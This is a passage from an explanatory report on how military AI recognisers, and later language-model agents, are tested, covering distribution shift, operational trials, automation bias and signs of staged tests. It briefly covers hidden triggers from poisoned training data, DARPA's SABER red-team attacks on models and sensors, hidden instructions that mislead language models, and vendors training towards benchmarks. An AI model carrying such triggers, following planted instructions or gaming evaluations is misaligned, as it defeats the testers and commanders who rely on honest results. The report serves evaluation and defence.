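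A system that is well calibrated in one set of conditions may be poorly calibrated in another, as happened with the Air Force's missile recogniser when its sensor changed. Testers therefore need a separate table for each important condition. They should also be wary of a rise in confidence by itself. Patil and colleagues report that their training method raised the share of predictions with more than 70% confidence from 8% to 53%, and they take this as a sign of better calibration, but it is such a sign only if at least 70% of those predictions were right.

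### Designed experiments

Testers who cannot afford every combination of conditions can vary several at once. In this invented plan, eight flights cover four conditions, and each flight passes over 50 vehicles:

| Flight | Terrain | Sun | Height | Weather | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Farmland | High | 1,000 m | Dry | 48 |
| 2 | Village | High | 1,000 m | Rain | 36 |
| 3 | Farmland | Low | 1,000 m | Rain | 32 |
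| 4 | Village | Low | 1,000 m | Dry | 40 |
| 5 | Farmland | High | 3,000 m | Rain | 35 |
| 6 | Village | High | 3,000 m | Dry | 43 |
| 7 | Farmland | Low | 3,000 m | Dry | 39 |
| 8 | Village | Low | 3,000 m | Rain | 27 |

Four flights had rain and four did not, and the other conditions balance out within each group. The recogniser found 65% of vehicles in rain and 85% in dry weather, so rain lowered the rate by 20 points. Across the same eight flights, the rate was 12 points lower in low sun and 6 points lower at the greater height. The 4-point difference between villages and farmland could easily be chance. Testers would need 20 flights to compare four with four for every condition if they changed one condition at a time.

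From these eight flights alone, testers cannot tell whether the recogniser has special trouble with low sun in villages or with rain at 3,000 metres. If they suspect such a combination, they have to fly the other eight of the 16 possible settings.

Combinatorial testing, which the Pentagon's manual on operational testing recommends, looks for faults that arise when conditions occur together. The 120 combinations of terrain, weather, sensor and target contain far fewer distinct pairs of conditions, and 20 well-chosen trials can include every pair at least once. This is a good way to find a recogniser that fails on one sensor in fog, but it does not measure an error rate, because many of the pairs occur only once or twice.

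### When live trials are few

Browne and Bailey expect that an AI system may need thousands of simulated sorties or test cases to build statistical confidence. Live ranges cannot supply that many, and they are too small for some weapons. DOT&E warned in its report for fiscal year 2025 that modern systems need far more airspace than is available, and it supports networks that combine live, recorded and simulated testing.

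Simulation is most useful for testing rare or dangerous conditions and for finding weak spots that testers can then check with live trials. It is less reliable for estimating error rates. The Pentagon's guidebook on developmental testing warns that a model trained on synthetic data will work in the field only if those data share the relevant patterns with reality, and that usually nobody knows beforehand which patterns matter. A simulated test has much the same weakness. Testers can check a simulator by flying some of its scenarios for real and comparing the results, including the failures.

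Earlier evidence can also stand in for some trials, if testers state how much weight they give it. Suppose they count 20 simulated flights as one live flight. Then 200 simulated flights without failure count as 10 live ones, and 12 more live successes would bring the total to the 22 needed to show 90% reliability at 90% confidence. This ratio is a judgement. If the simulator were worthless, the 12 live flights alone would give only 72% confidence, so a careful report would include both confidence figures. Results from an earlier version of the software need a similar discount, and a large one if the vendor has retrained the model since.

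### Government test tools

The Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, runs the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), which develops software for testing models. Besides RealLabel, its tools include Terminus, which splits a dataset so that each part has a fair share of every subgroup, and Gradient, which writes standard test reports as slides. The RAVEN platform supplies open-source tools to teams without their own. These tools save labour, but balancing subgroups does not prevent leakage, so someone still has to keep frames from one flight in the same part of the split. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC*, a page by one of the programme's contractors, describes defence testing as fragmented, with programmes building separate tools that may not work together.

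In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to commercial technology firms, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence gave companies 13 days to respond to a request for a broader testing system. The project, MYSTIC DEPOT, seeks a set of government benchmarks and an "evaluation harness", software that would run any vendor's AI through them, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026). The harness must work on classified networks and on computers with no outside connection, simulate poor communications, and compare people alone, AI alone, and the two together. That comparison would give buyers the baseline that vendors' claims usually lack. According to *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026), the system must also define what counts as a good score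 and must not favour particular vendors or designs.

A common harness would make vendors' scores comparable, which they rarely are now. The government wants one design for many programmes, but an error rate depends on the terrain, the sensor and how rare the targets are, so each programme would still have to collect its own test data to get scores relevant to its mission. Vendors will also train towards any benchmark that stays in use. In its request, the government asks for "gaming resistance", but the surest protection is to keep the test data secret and replace them regularly.

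The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has taken that approach in a civilian programme. Its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes a sealed environment in which developers can have their models scored on data they never see. In August 2026 NIST also published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* and took comments on it until October. The sealed testing is voluntary, so a vendor who expects a poor score can stay away. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* criticises the Department of Defense for having no enforceable standard benchmarks for AI safety, and proposes building them into its process for buying AI models.

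## Step three: test unfamiliar conditions and enemy interference

An error rate measured on independent data holds only for conditions like those in the data. Forces move to new theatres and change their sensors, and an enemy tries to create conditions that the developer never recorded. Testers therefore need to make conditions worse on purpose, measure how far performance falls, and check whether the system gives any warning of the drop.

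### Why a good model fails in a new place

A trained model may rely partly on the background, as Shaya's network did with radar images of vehicles. In a new theatre, that background is missing or misleading. The change can come from something as minor as dirt on a sensor or an update to its software, according to the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023). *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) reports that infrared images from drones also vary with height, weather and time of day.

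The model may give no sign that it is failing. A typical classifier computes a score for each category and converts the scores into confidences that add up to 100%. If the scores are *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, the confidence in category *i* is

exp(*s*ᵢ) / (exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + …).

A recogniser whose only categories are tank, truck and launcher has no way to label an object as something else. If it gives a combine harvester scores of 6, 2 and 1 for those categories, it reports a tank with 98% confidence. The formula that converts scores into confidence only compares the categories with one another, so it can't show that the object resembles none of them. A system that only raises alerts can fail by raising none, which is even harder to notice.

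### Recognisers outside their training conditions

Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026), in *SULAND_v2*, trained 35 detectors to find two types of small landmine in images from a ground robot in Italy. The mines were inert or replicas. They then tested the detectors on more Italian images and on images from the United States, where the vegetation, slopes, camera viewpoint and appearance of the mines differed. All 35 scored lower on the American images, but by very different amounts:

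| Detector | Recall, Italy | Recall, US | Precision, Italy | Precision, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv12-Small | 84.7% | 39.7% | 91.8% | 45.9% |
| D-FINE-XLarge | 76.4% | 36.1% | 91.1% | 97.8% |
| RF-DETR-Large | 80.5% | 67.5% | 93.2% | 88.3% |

YOLOv12-Small had the best overall score in Italy, so a buyer with only the Italian results might well have chosen it. RF-DETR-Large kept far more of its performance on the American images, though it runs about 18 times slower. D-FINE-XLarge missed almost two-thirds of the mines in the American images. This failure is the hardest to notice, because nearly all its alerts were right and a soldier who checked each one would have found little wrong. Its precision was high partly because 81% of the American images contained a mine, compared with 27% of the Italian test images.

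The American images came from only ten video sequences, and several conditions changed at once, so the experiment can't show which change lowered performance. Labeling errors can also make a detector look worse than it is. An earlier release of the dataset had swapped the names of the two mines in the American images. Correcting the names raised the average score of five detectors from 10 to 35 out of 100, with no change to their predictions. Testers who see scores collapse in a new region should recheck the labels before concluding that the model failed.

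*ATRNet-STAR* separates the causes by changing one condition at a time in its radar images of civilian vehicles. Under familiar conditions, the best of ten methods identified 96% of vehicles. The best result fell to 89% on a new radar band, 43% at steeper viewing angles, and 34% when the vehicles moved from open ground to cities, factories and woodland. When the Air Force's missile recogniser failed in 2021, both its sensor and its viewing angle had changed. These results suggest that the angle may have contributed more to that failure, although the recogniser may not have used radar.

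Combat footage can vary just as much within one war. Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, ran a general-purpose image model on 289 images of military vehicles from three Ukrainian videos. It classified 81%, 88% and 45% of the images correctly in the three videos, depending on video quality. Three videos are too few to show how often a unit would get footage as bad as the worst one.

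Alblas and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO also tried software that groups similar test images and describes what they share, which should help testers see where errors cluster. The software could pick out artificial disturbances in photographs of dogs, but its descriptions of the military images overlapped. It could help testers find weak spots faster but is not ready to replace them.

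Networks trained in the same way can behave differently in new conditions. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025) trained 50 networks on simulated radar images of ten military vehicles, varying only the networks' random starting values. They scored between 88% and 97% on more simulated images of the same kind, but between 11% and 96% on 114 real images taken from a steeper angle. A good result in unfamiliar conditions therefore applies only to the version tested, not to one retrained on the same data.

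### Six tests and their pass marks

A system can pass this kind of test by staying within its required error rate, or by detecting the problem and falling back safely in time. The pass marks below for the vehicle recogniser and a drone that carries it are invented.

| Condition | What testers measure | Example of a pass |
|---|---|---|
| New region or season | Recall and false-alarm rate in places and seasons missing from the training data | At least 90% recall in the worst one, with false alarms within the limit |
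| Degraded sensor | The same rates as blur, rain, dirt or missing pixels increase | Meets the requirement up to a stated level; stops alerts within five seconds beyond it |
| Lost link or jamming | Mission success with and without interference; position error; time to fall back | Success drops by at most 10 points; no attack without authorisation |
| Camouflage and decoys | Share of hidden vehicles found; share of decoys flagged | Better than trained analysts on both |
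| Tampered training data | Share of planted errors that the developer's checks find; time for a monitor to react to a simulated failure | Checks find 95%; monitor reacts within five seconds |
| Attack on surrounding software | What a friendly attack team can read, change or block, and whether anyone notices | No unnoticed change to the model or its output in four weeks |

To see how a model performs in new regions, developers can leave out one region at a time, retrain the model on the rest, and test it on the region left out. The worst result matters most to a commander deploying to another new region, and an average would hide it. Testers should also try the final version in a region not used in its training or earlier tests, because retrained copies of a model can differ widely.

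A developer whose model fails in a new region can add training data for that region, including synthetic data. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) describes detectors trained with synthetic aerial images, which scored 4 to 23% better than detectors trained only on the original region. A buyer would still need fresh, real images to confirm the gain.

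Testers can cheaply simulate degraded sensors by using a computer to add blur or rain to the data in exact steps. However, the simulated effects may not match real ones, so some trials need real rain and dirt. For example, researchers often imitate an obstruction by blanking out part of a radar image, but *ATRNet-STAR* shows that real trees also add echoes of their own.

Testers should fly each route twice, once with jamming and once without, against the same targets. They should cut the drone's link to its operator at launch, in mid-flight and during the final approach, because the safe response differs at each stage. They also need to measure how accurately the drone navigates without satellites. A drone whose estimated position drifts by 1% of the distance flown will be 100 metres off after 10 kilometres. Before delivery, such tests could have exposed some of the weaknesses that Ghost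 and HX-2 drones showed in Ukraine.

**Camouflage and decoys.** Decoys can sharply reduce precision even when the software classifies ordinary traffic well. At the limits set in step one, the recogniser raises 95 correct alerts and 24 false ones, a precision of 80%. If the enemy adds 100 decoys and the software flags 60 of them, precision falls to 53%. The analysts who serve as the baseline must face the same decoys, since people also mistake decoys for real targets.

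An ordinary test on clean data should reveal tampering with training data that makes a model worse overall, but it will not reveal a hidden trigger, because the model behaves normally until it encounters a particular sign the attacker chose. The National Academies consider testing for every possible trigger intractable. They advise restricting access to the data and adding a monitor that checks performance in use. Testers can simulate a triggered failure to see whether the monitor reacts. They can also plant known errors in a copy of the training data to see how many the developer's checks catch.

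The Academies warn that ordinary software and network weaknesses often matter more than attacks specific to AI. For example, an intruder who can change a recogniser's output doesn't need to fool its camera. Systems built on language models need further tests because instructions hidden in text can mislead them.

### DARPA's SABER programme

Most published attacks on AI took place in laboratories or simulations, where conditions are much easier to control than on a battlefield. The security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown", according to *SABER*, a programme page from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The programme aims to build a red team, a group that plays the enemy, which combines physical deception, attacks on the model, hacking and electronic warfare. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian,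 called earlier thinking "overly focused on the model", when the sensors, data and links are also vulnerable.

The plan in Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, has two nine-month exercises, one with a self-driving ground vehicle and one with a drone. Testers measure the vehicle's average speed and the drone's mission success with and without interference. For the vehicle, if *B* is the speed without interference and *N* the speed under attack, *P* = *N*/*B* is the share that survives. The red team's effectiveness is

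*R* = 1 / (*aP* + *bT* + *cC*),

where *T* and *C* are the time and cost of preparing the attack, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and the weights *a*, *b* and *c* add up to 1.

Suppose the weights are equal and a vehicle normally averages 20 km/h. An attack that slows it to 8 km/h, with *T* at 0.2 and *C* at 0.3, scores 3.3. An attack that slows it to 2 km/h, with *T* at 0.9 and *C* at 0.8, scores 1.7. The formula ranks the first attack higher, even though it slows the vehicle less, because it is quick and cheap. That ranking is sensible if an enemy could repeat the attack every day, but it depends on the weights. Average speed also would not show whether an attack had sent the vehicle to the wrong place at a normal speed.

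The red team will receive different amounts of information about the systems, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). This should show how much protection comes from the enemy's ignorance, which may not last once a drone has crashed in enemy territory. There appear to be no published results yet. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a contract in February, and in May Kitware (2026) announced a two-year contract that includes field tests.

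### Detecting that conditions have changed

A system can hand over control or stop only if something detects that it has left its operating conditions. Software can easily compare a drone's height, position and local time with the approved limits, but identifying a dirty lens or an unfamiliar landscape requires a detector that examines the images.

Rainey and colleagues tested a common design for detecting unfamiliar images. A network converts each image into a list of 256 numbers just before it chooses a vehicle type. The detector measures the distance from this list to the nearest one in a reference set of familiar images. It flags any new image whose distance exceeds a threshold, set so that 1% of the reference images exceed it. The detector flagged all 7,200 photographs of small objects and all 7,200 images of random noise.

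Predicting errors on real radar images proved much harder. These are approximate counts for the most accurate of the four networks that they examined in detail:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network wrong | 96 | 76 | 172 |
| Network right | 336 | 837 | 1,173 |
| Total | 432 | 913 | 1,345 |

The missed-warning rate is the share of wrong answers that were not flagged (76 of 172, or 44%). The false-alarm rate is the share of right answers that were flagged (336 of 1,173, or 29%). Across the four networks, missed warnings ranged from 44 to 77% and false alarms from 14 to 29%. If an analyst took over every flagged image in the table, the network would be right on 92% of the rest, compared with 87% of all images, but the analyst would have to examine nearly a third of the images.

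The same detector flagged 91% of simulated images that lacked the noise added in training, although the network got over 93% of them right. Rainey and colleagues conclude that unfamiliarity is a poor substitute for a measure of accuracy. Testers therefore need to score a detector against the recogniser's errors as well as a list of unapproved conditions, because a detector that flags every snowy image will mostly raise needless alarms if the recogniser works well in snow.

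False alarms are a bigger problem with video, because at 30 frames a second even a 1% false-alarm rate produces a warning about every three seconds. Operators would soon switch the warnings off. The software could instead wait until half the frames in a four-second window look unfamiliar. That would catch a change in the weather but could miss one strange vehicle crossing the picture.

Testers also need to time the whole response, from the change in conditions until the system stops or a person takes over. They should count how often the red team can force a shutdown, because an enemy who can easily trigger the warning can disable the recogniser without deceiving it.

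### Testing against an inventive enemy

Tests cannot include a trick that nobody has thought of yet. A system that withstands 299 attacks in a row has shown 99% reliability only against those kinds of attack, and the enemy will look for others. Passing the tests could even do harm if it leads a commander to trust the system against an opponent who is still experimenting with new attacks.

*White paper* (2026), on transferring civilian research to defence, points out that testing a model only in normal conditions gives no evidence of how it behaves against an enemy. Failed tests are more conclusive than passed ones, because an enemy can only lower a model's performance. In *ATRNet-STAR*, the method that coped best with steeper angles was trained on images at 15 degrees. It identified 63% of vehicles at 30 degrees, 45% at 45 degrees and 21% at 60 degrees. These figures are the most a unit should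 expect against an enemy, so a unit that needs 60% can rule out using the method at 45 or 60 degrees.

This reply works well for conditions that vary by degree, such as viewing angle, rain or the strength of jamming. It works less well for deception, where one new trick might cut a recogniser's success rate from 90% to almost nothing, with no gradual decline as a warning. Limits on use then have to allow for complete failure, for example by requiring confirmation from a different type of sensor before an attack. Reports of a new enemy technique should also lead to new tests.

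Automated searches can find some ways to trick a system before the enemy does. *White paper* describes software that looks for failures across many simulated scenarios, which is far cheaper than discovering them in the field. The software does not yet test jamming, false signals or blocked sensors, which are listed as "next steps".

Live tests are short of equipment. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* calls for more jammers, enough movable mock-ups of enemy vehicles with realistic camouflage and decoys, and more trained red teams. Recent electronic-warfare programmes for ships had only two threat models that intelligence agencies had validated for operational tests.

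## Step four: test the whole system with its operators

A recogniser can pass every test so far and still be of little use to the unit that receives it, because those tests mostly measure the software. An operational test covers the whole chain, including the camera, the radio that carries the alert, the tired sergeant who reads it and the commander who has to act in time. If an alert about a truck moving at 40 km/h takes 90 seconds to reach the commander, a position that was exact when the camera recorded it is a kilometre out.

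The US Army's M157 rifle sight is not an AI product, but it shows the problem in a simple form. It has a laser rangefinder and a computer that works out how to aim. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says that when soldiers tried the sight in October 2024, most of the automatic rifles that carried it did not hold their zero, meaning that sight and barrel drifted out of line. Even if the computer's answer was correct, the bullet would still miss, so testing the computer alone could not have found the fault.

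### How testers run an operational test

The test crew should have the same rank and experience as the people who will use the system, and should get only the training and manuals that those people will get. For example, the US Army drew a platoon from two air-defence battalions for a 2024 trial of a new air-defence launcher.

The crew also needs all the equipment, in the version that forces will receive. In the launcher trial, the soldiers completed only 22 of 52 planned reloads because the vehicles that lift the missiles into place kept breaking down. Testing only the launcher and its software would not have revealed the breakdowns.

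The tempo of the test matters as much as the equipment. Testers should run whole shifts with as many alerts per hour as they expect in war, while the crew carries out its other usual duties, such as answering the radio and moving position. Some shifts should be almost empty, because a person who has seen nothing for five hours may miss an important alert.

An opposing force plays the enemy, with its own commander who can choose routes, hide vehicles, jam radios and change plans when something works. Nobody fires live weapons at the crew, so computers calculate who would have been hit. DOT&E wants more investment in a system that makes these calculations in real time by combining the positions of real aircraft and ground threats with models of the weapons.

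Testers then score the results against the true situation, which they know from trackers on the vehicles and recordings of radio signals. The crew and the vendor must not see these data during the test. Suppose 100 enemy vehicles cross the area. Cameras capture 70 of them, the recogniser flags 63, the operator opens 45 of those alerts, and 40 reports reach the commander in time. The recogniser's recall is 90%, but the whole system finds only 40% of the vehicles. The 30 vehicles that no camera captured would not appear in the software's log. In this case, the buyer should probably get more cameras and a better alert screen before paying for a better model.

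### Effectiveness, suitability and survivability

US testers sum up an operational test in three judgements, which apply to a unit equipped with the system. These are DOT&E's results for the systems it was able to judge:

| Judgement | Question | Passed in fiscal 2025 | Passed in fiscal 2016–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Can the unit complete its mission? | 4 of 11 (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
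| Suitability | Is the system reliable, available, safe and practical to learn and use? | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Survivability | Does it keep working under attack, including cyberattack? | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

A recogniser that finds enough vehicles but shuts down in the heat every two hours could be effective but unsuitable. For weapons, testers also judge lethality in live-fire tests, which GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) describes as realistic tests of survivability and lethality on systems configured for combat.

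The fall in effectiveness from 53% to 4 out of 11 systems could easily be chance, because the 95% interval for such a small sample runs from about 15 to 65%. The nine-year record is more informative. Over that period, about half of the systems that DOT&E judged fell short on effectiveness and about half on suitability, mostly after years of development and many earlier tests.

The tests have gaps too. DOT&E considered 16 of 26 test programmes adequate, six partly adequate and four inadequate. Programmes often fell short because the version tested differed from the one in the field, the range could not provide realistic conditions, or there were too few data. In 10 of its 28 system reports, DOT&E lacked the data to judge one or more of the three qualities.

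The public report contains little about AI. One of the closer examples is Cloud-Based Command and Control, software for the American and Canadian centres that guard North American airspace. It merges their radar and other data into one air picture and offers "automated decision aids", though DOT&E does not say whether these use machine learning. The Air Force put eight releases through developmental tests from June 2023. It delayed the first operational assessment by about a year because the software was immature, and held it in September 2025.

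DOT&E found that test adequate for its limited purpose but deferred its verdict on the software to an independent report planned for early 2026. The annual report therefore contains no evidence on whether the aids improve decisions. The military command that would use the software was due to decide whether to accept it in the last quarter of 2025, before the independent report was due.

DOT&E has even less data on Block 20, new software for the centres that plan air campaigns, and too little to comment on its effectiveness or suitability. The Air Force has been deploying the software in stages without an operational test. For many other systems, the details are in classified reports. The public record has also become harder to find. DOT&E has removed links to annual reports going back 25 years, according to POGO, a watchdog group that has put copies online.

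### Operators alone, the machine alone, and both together

A crew that does well with AI in an operational test might have done as well without it. To find out whether the AI helped, testers need three results on equally hard scenarios: operators alone, the AI alone, and operators using the AI. Each crew should work both with and without the AI, and the order should vary between crews so that practice does not favour either condition.

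The US Air Force has made part of this comparison in its DASH experiments. In the second experiment, in mid-2025, six companies and an Air Force team had two weeks to build software that matches aircraft and weapons to targets. Crews with the software then competed against crews without it. Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force told The War Zone, in *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while the operators took 16 minutes to produce three.

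Not all ten plans were usable. One kind of mistake was choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. According to a Department of Defense release, the software was about as accurate as people, and a single adjustment would have raised one product's share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%. The software could make such mistakes and still match people's accuracy, because people make bad plans too. If a person took two minutes to check the ten plans, the person and the software together would still be about seven times faster than operators alone.

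The third experiment produced a much larger gap between software and people. The Air Force Test Center's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the best software reached 97% "viability and tactical validity", while people took about 19 minutes and only 48% of their plans were viable. That comparison is between the best of several programs and typical human performance. A buyer would also want to know whether the judges could tell which plans came from the software, and a commander would need the viability figure for the plans that crews chose with the software's help.

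That figure is hard to guess from the other two. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) notes that teams of people and AI sometimes fall short of expectations, particularly where AI alone does better than people alone. Some arithmetic shows how this can happen.

Suppose a machine makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer who catches half of the errors lets 50 through, and one who catches one in ten lets 90 through. Reviewers also reject some good recommendations. If *a* is the share of recommendations that are right, *k* the share of right ones that the reviewer accepts, and *c* the share of wrong ones that the reviewer catches, then

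share of correct decisions = *ak* + (1 − *a*)*c*.

Here *a* is 0.9. A reviewer who accepts 95% of the good recommendations and catches half of the errors gets 90.5% of decisions right, slightly better than the machine's 90%. If the same reviewer catches only one error in ten, the result is 86.5%, worse than the machine alone. This reviewer has to catch 45% of the errors to break even.

A commander may still prefer the reviewer, because approving a strike on a school is far worse than rejecting a real target. But the second reviewer only slightly reduces the share of approvals that are wrong. Of the 945 recommendations this person approves, 90 (9.5%) are wrong, compared with 10% if nobody checks.

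### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias largely determines whether a real reviewer resembles the first or the second. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) divides it into errors of omission, where people fail to act because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission, where they act on the machine's bad advice. The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is rejecting machine advice that deserves trust.

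Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. The cadets made an identification in a hypothetical military targeting task, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. They were less prone to bias and trusted the algorithm more appropriately than 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries who had done the same experiment earlier.

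This is mildly good news for armed forces, since one could expect soldiers used to following procedures to defer to a machine, but it is weak evidence about an operations centre. The cadets were students who answered a survey in about 12 minutes, without fatigue or real consequences. Only 45% of those invited completed it, and they may have been the more interested ones. Cadets also differ from the public in ways other than their West Point training, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the training was responsible. Nor can a commander use a difference between two groups to work out how many wrong targets a particular crew would approve.

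Asking for an answer both before and after the advice is a good method, and testers can copy it. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of operators who watch for cyberattacks on drones, uses it to separate justified trust from blind trust. Two measures matter:

- Of the cases where the operator was wrong at first and the AI was right, how often did the operator switch to the right answer?
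- Of the cases where the operator was right at first and the AI was wrong, how often did the operator stay with the right answer?

Suppose an operator switches in 90 of 100 cases of the first kind but stays firm in only 5 of 50 of the second. This operator follows the machine nine times in ten, whether it is right or wrong. A simple count of how often operators take advice would show only that they like the software. Writing down an answer first takes time, though, and may make operators more careful than they would be in service.

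Higher accuracy can make the bias worse. An earlier review, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made significantly more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Someone who has seen 500 correct recommendations in a row has little reason to study the next one. An improved model can therefore bring less benefit than its test score suggests. If developers halve the machine's errors from 100 to 50 per 1,000 recommendations, but the reviewer relaxes and catches a tenth of them instead of half, 45 errors get through instead of 50. Testers should repeat the test with operators after a model improves as well as after it gets worse.

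Too little trust is also common. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review that found under-reliance more often than over-reliance, with large differences between settings. In DARPA tests some years ago, a pilot switched off an AI cockpit assistant, convinced that it was dangerous. Kahn and colleagues describe a deadly case from 1988, when the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Telling operators to distrust the system is therefore not a safe remedy for automation bias.

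### Measuring human review with planted errors

Testers can measure any reviewer's catch rate by planting errors in the queue, as supervisors could have done with Lavender's names. They need to do this at operational tempo, because careful checking takes time. The results might look like this, for an invented machine with 100 errors in every 1,000 recommendations:

| Time per recommendation | Planted errors caught, of 100 | Real errors approved per 1,000 | Reviewer hours per 1,000 |
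|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 50 | 50 | 33 |
| 1 minute | 30 | 70 | 17 |
| 20 seconds | 10 | 90 | 6 |

A vendor could run the test at two minutes per review and truthfully report that reviewers catch half of all errors. But if the unit has one reviewer for 1,000 recommendations a day, only the last row, at twenty seconds per review, fits into a shift. Officers also described twenty-second reviews of Lavender's names, although Kahn and colleagues think the reports of such quick decisions were probably wrong.

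Planting more errors makes the result more precise. If a reviewer catches 10 of 100, the 95% interval for the catch rate is about 6 to 17%, but if the reviewer catches 2 of 20, it is about 3 to 30%. Testers should spread the planted errors over several reviewers and the whole shift, including its last hour. Planted errors also have to be rare, because if they double the usual number of errors, reviewers may notice that something is wrong and look harder than they normally would.

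Planted errors can also help estimate how many real errors the machine makes when the correct answers are unknown. If reviewers catch half of the planted errors and also reject 50 real recommendations that prove to be wrong, the machine probably made about 100 errors, and reviewers missed about 50 of them. This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. A hospital with a red cross on its roof, for example, would be too easy. The best source of planted errors is the machine's own mistakes in earlier tests.

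The test should include some errors that reviewers can't catch from what is on their screen, such as a school that an old database lists as a barracks. If reviewers miss these but catch most of the others, they need another source of information, because more time or training won't help. If they miss both kinds, the cause may be haste or automation bias.

Measures like these are not yet routine. The US Department of Defense concedes in its *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) that its measures of how people and autonomous systems work together are not "comprehensive or mature". *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* treats operators' ability to supervise AI under operational conditions as an important thing to test, but does not set a pass mark. Surveys are more familiar, and DOT&E reasonably considers them to be often the only way to learn about workload, fatigue and frustration.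 However, an operator who feels confident may still be approving nine in ten of the system's errors.

### What a simulation can replace

Simulation lets testers test a system against enemy forces they cannot reproduce on a range. For the F-35 fighter, they simulated dense enemy defences in the Joint Simulation Environment, which DOT&E considered critical to an adequate test.

Simulation can also fail completely. The 2024 trial of the air-defence launcher included a phase of many simulated engagements. The Army had not accredited the missile model, or formally accepted it as good enough for this use, and in most engagements the model failed to simulate the missile's flight. DOT&E discarded the whole phase and judged the launcher's effectiveness from two live missile tests. It concluded only that the launcher could defeat some of its intended threats. In fiscal 2025 DOT&E also rejected one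 test plan and one programme's overall test strategy because there were not enough resources to check their simulations.

Human behaviour is particularly hard to simulate. If an engineer programs a virtual reviewer to catch half of all errors, the simulated review will catch half of all errors, and testers will learn nothing about real reviewers. Putting real crews in a simulator is much better, because testers can measure how many errors they catch. But these crews are under less stress than they would be in combat, because they know that nobody will die, and they are usually less tired, because they work normal hours.

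### Signs of a staged test

A scripted demonstration can show that a system is able to work, but it is weak evidence of how often the system will work, since the organisers can choose the conditions and repeat a failed attempt. A new Army air-defence radar demonstrated its capability in four missile flight tests in fiscal 2025, but DOT&E did not count those tests towards its judgement of effectiveness because the setting was non-operational.

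Good weather is one of the easier signs to spot that a test may overstate a system's performance. If a drone hits 90% of its targets on clear days and 40% on others, and four days in ten are clear, its overall hit rate is 60%. A vendor who waits for a clear day will show 90%. Testers can guard against this by setting the dates in advance or by reporting every day the vendor declined to fly.

Another sign is that vendor staff are operating the system. An engineer who built the software knows which button freezes the screen and which warnings to ignore. Sometimes the reason is innocent, such as no soldier having been trained yet, but the result still depends on the engineer's knowledge. Testers can check this by having soldiers repeat the same runs without help and comparing the scores.

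The lack of an opposing force is probably the most serious flaw in a test, because jamming, decoys and surprises account for much of the difference between a range and a war. Helsing's HX-2, for example, did far worse in Ukraine than on the ranges. A scripted enemy is not much better, since the crew may know where to point the camera.

Other signs are in the paperwork. The hardest trial may be missing, as in the launcher programme, where the Army cancelled a flight test with several targets at once. The tested version may differ from the one on order, or the organisers may have barred the team that simulates cyberattacks from some networks. Range safety, cost and broken equipment can explain any of these, but the buyer should still ask for a list of everything the testers planned but did not do, and treat those conditions as untested.

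## Testing language models and agents

The methods described so far suit a recogniser, because testers can label each image, mark each alert right or wrong, and expect the same software to behave the same way next week. Language models are harder to test for four reasons. They answer open questions that have many acceptable answers, such as what an enemy brigade did overnight. They can answer the same question differently each time. Vendors replace them every few months or more often. Google released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. Finally, a language model that runs an agent acts over many steps, any of which can go wrong.

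Armed forces already use language models in war. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign. In June 2026 the Department of Defense launched Agent Network, whose agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

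### Eight assumptions behind existing tests

Ulysse Richard, Heather Frase and colleagues examined how far existing methods could support such a promise in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, published in August 2026. They screened 26 documents, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 test practices. They also interviewed a dozen experts. They then worked out what the practices take for granted about the system under test, and arrived at eight assumptions in four groups:

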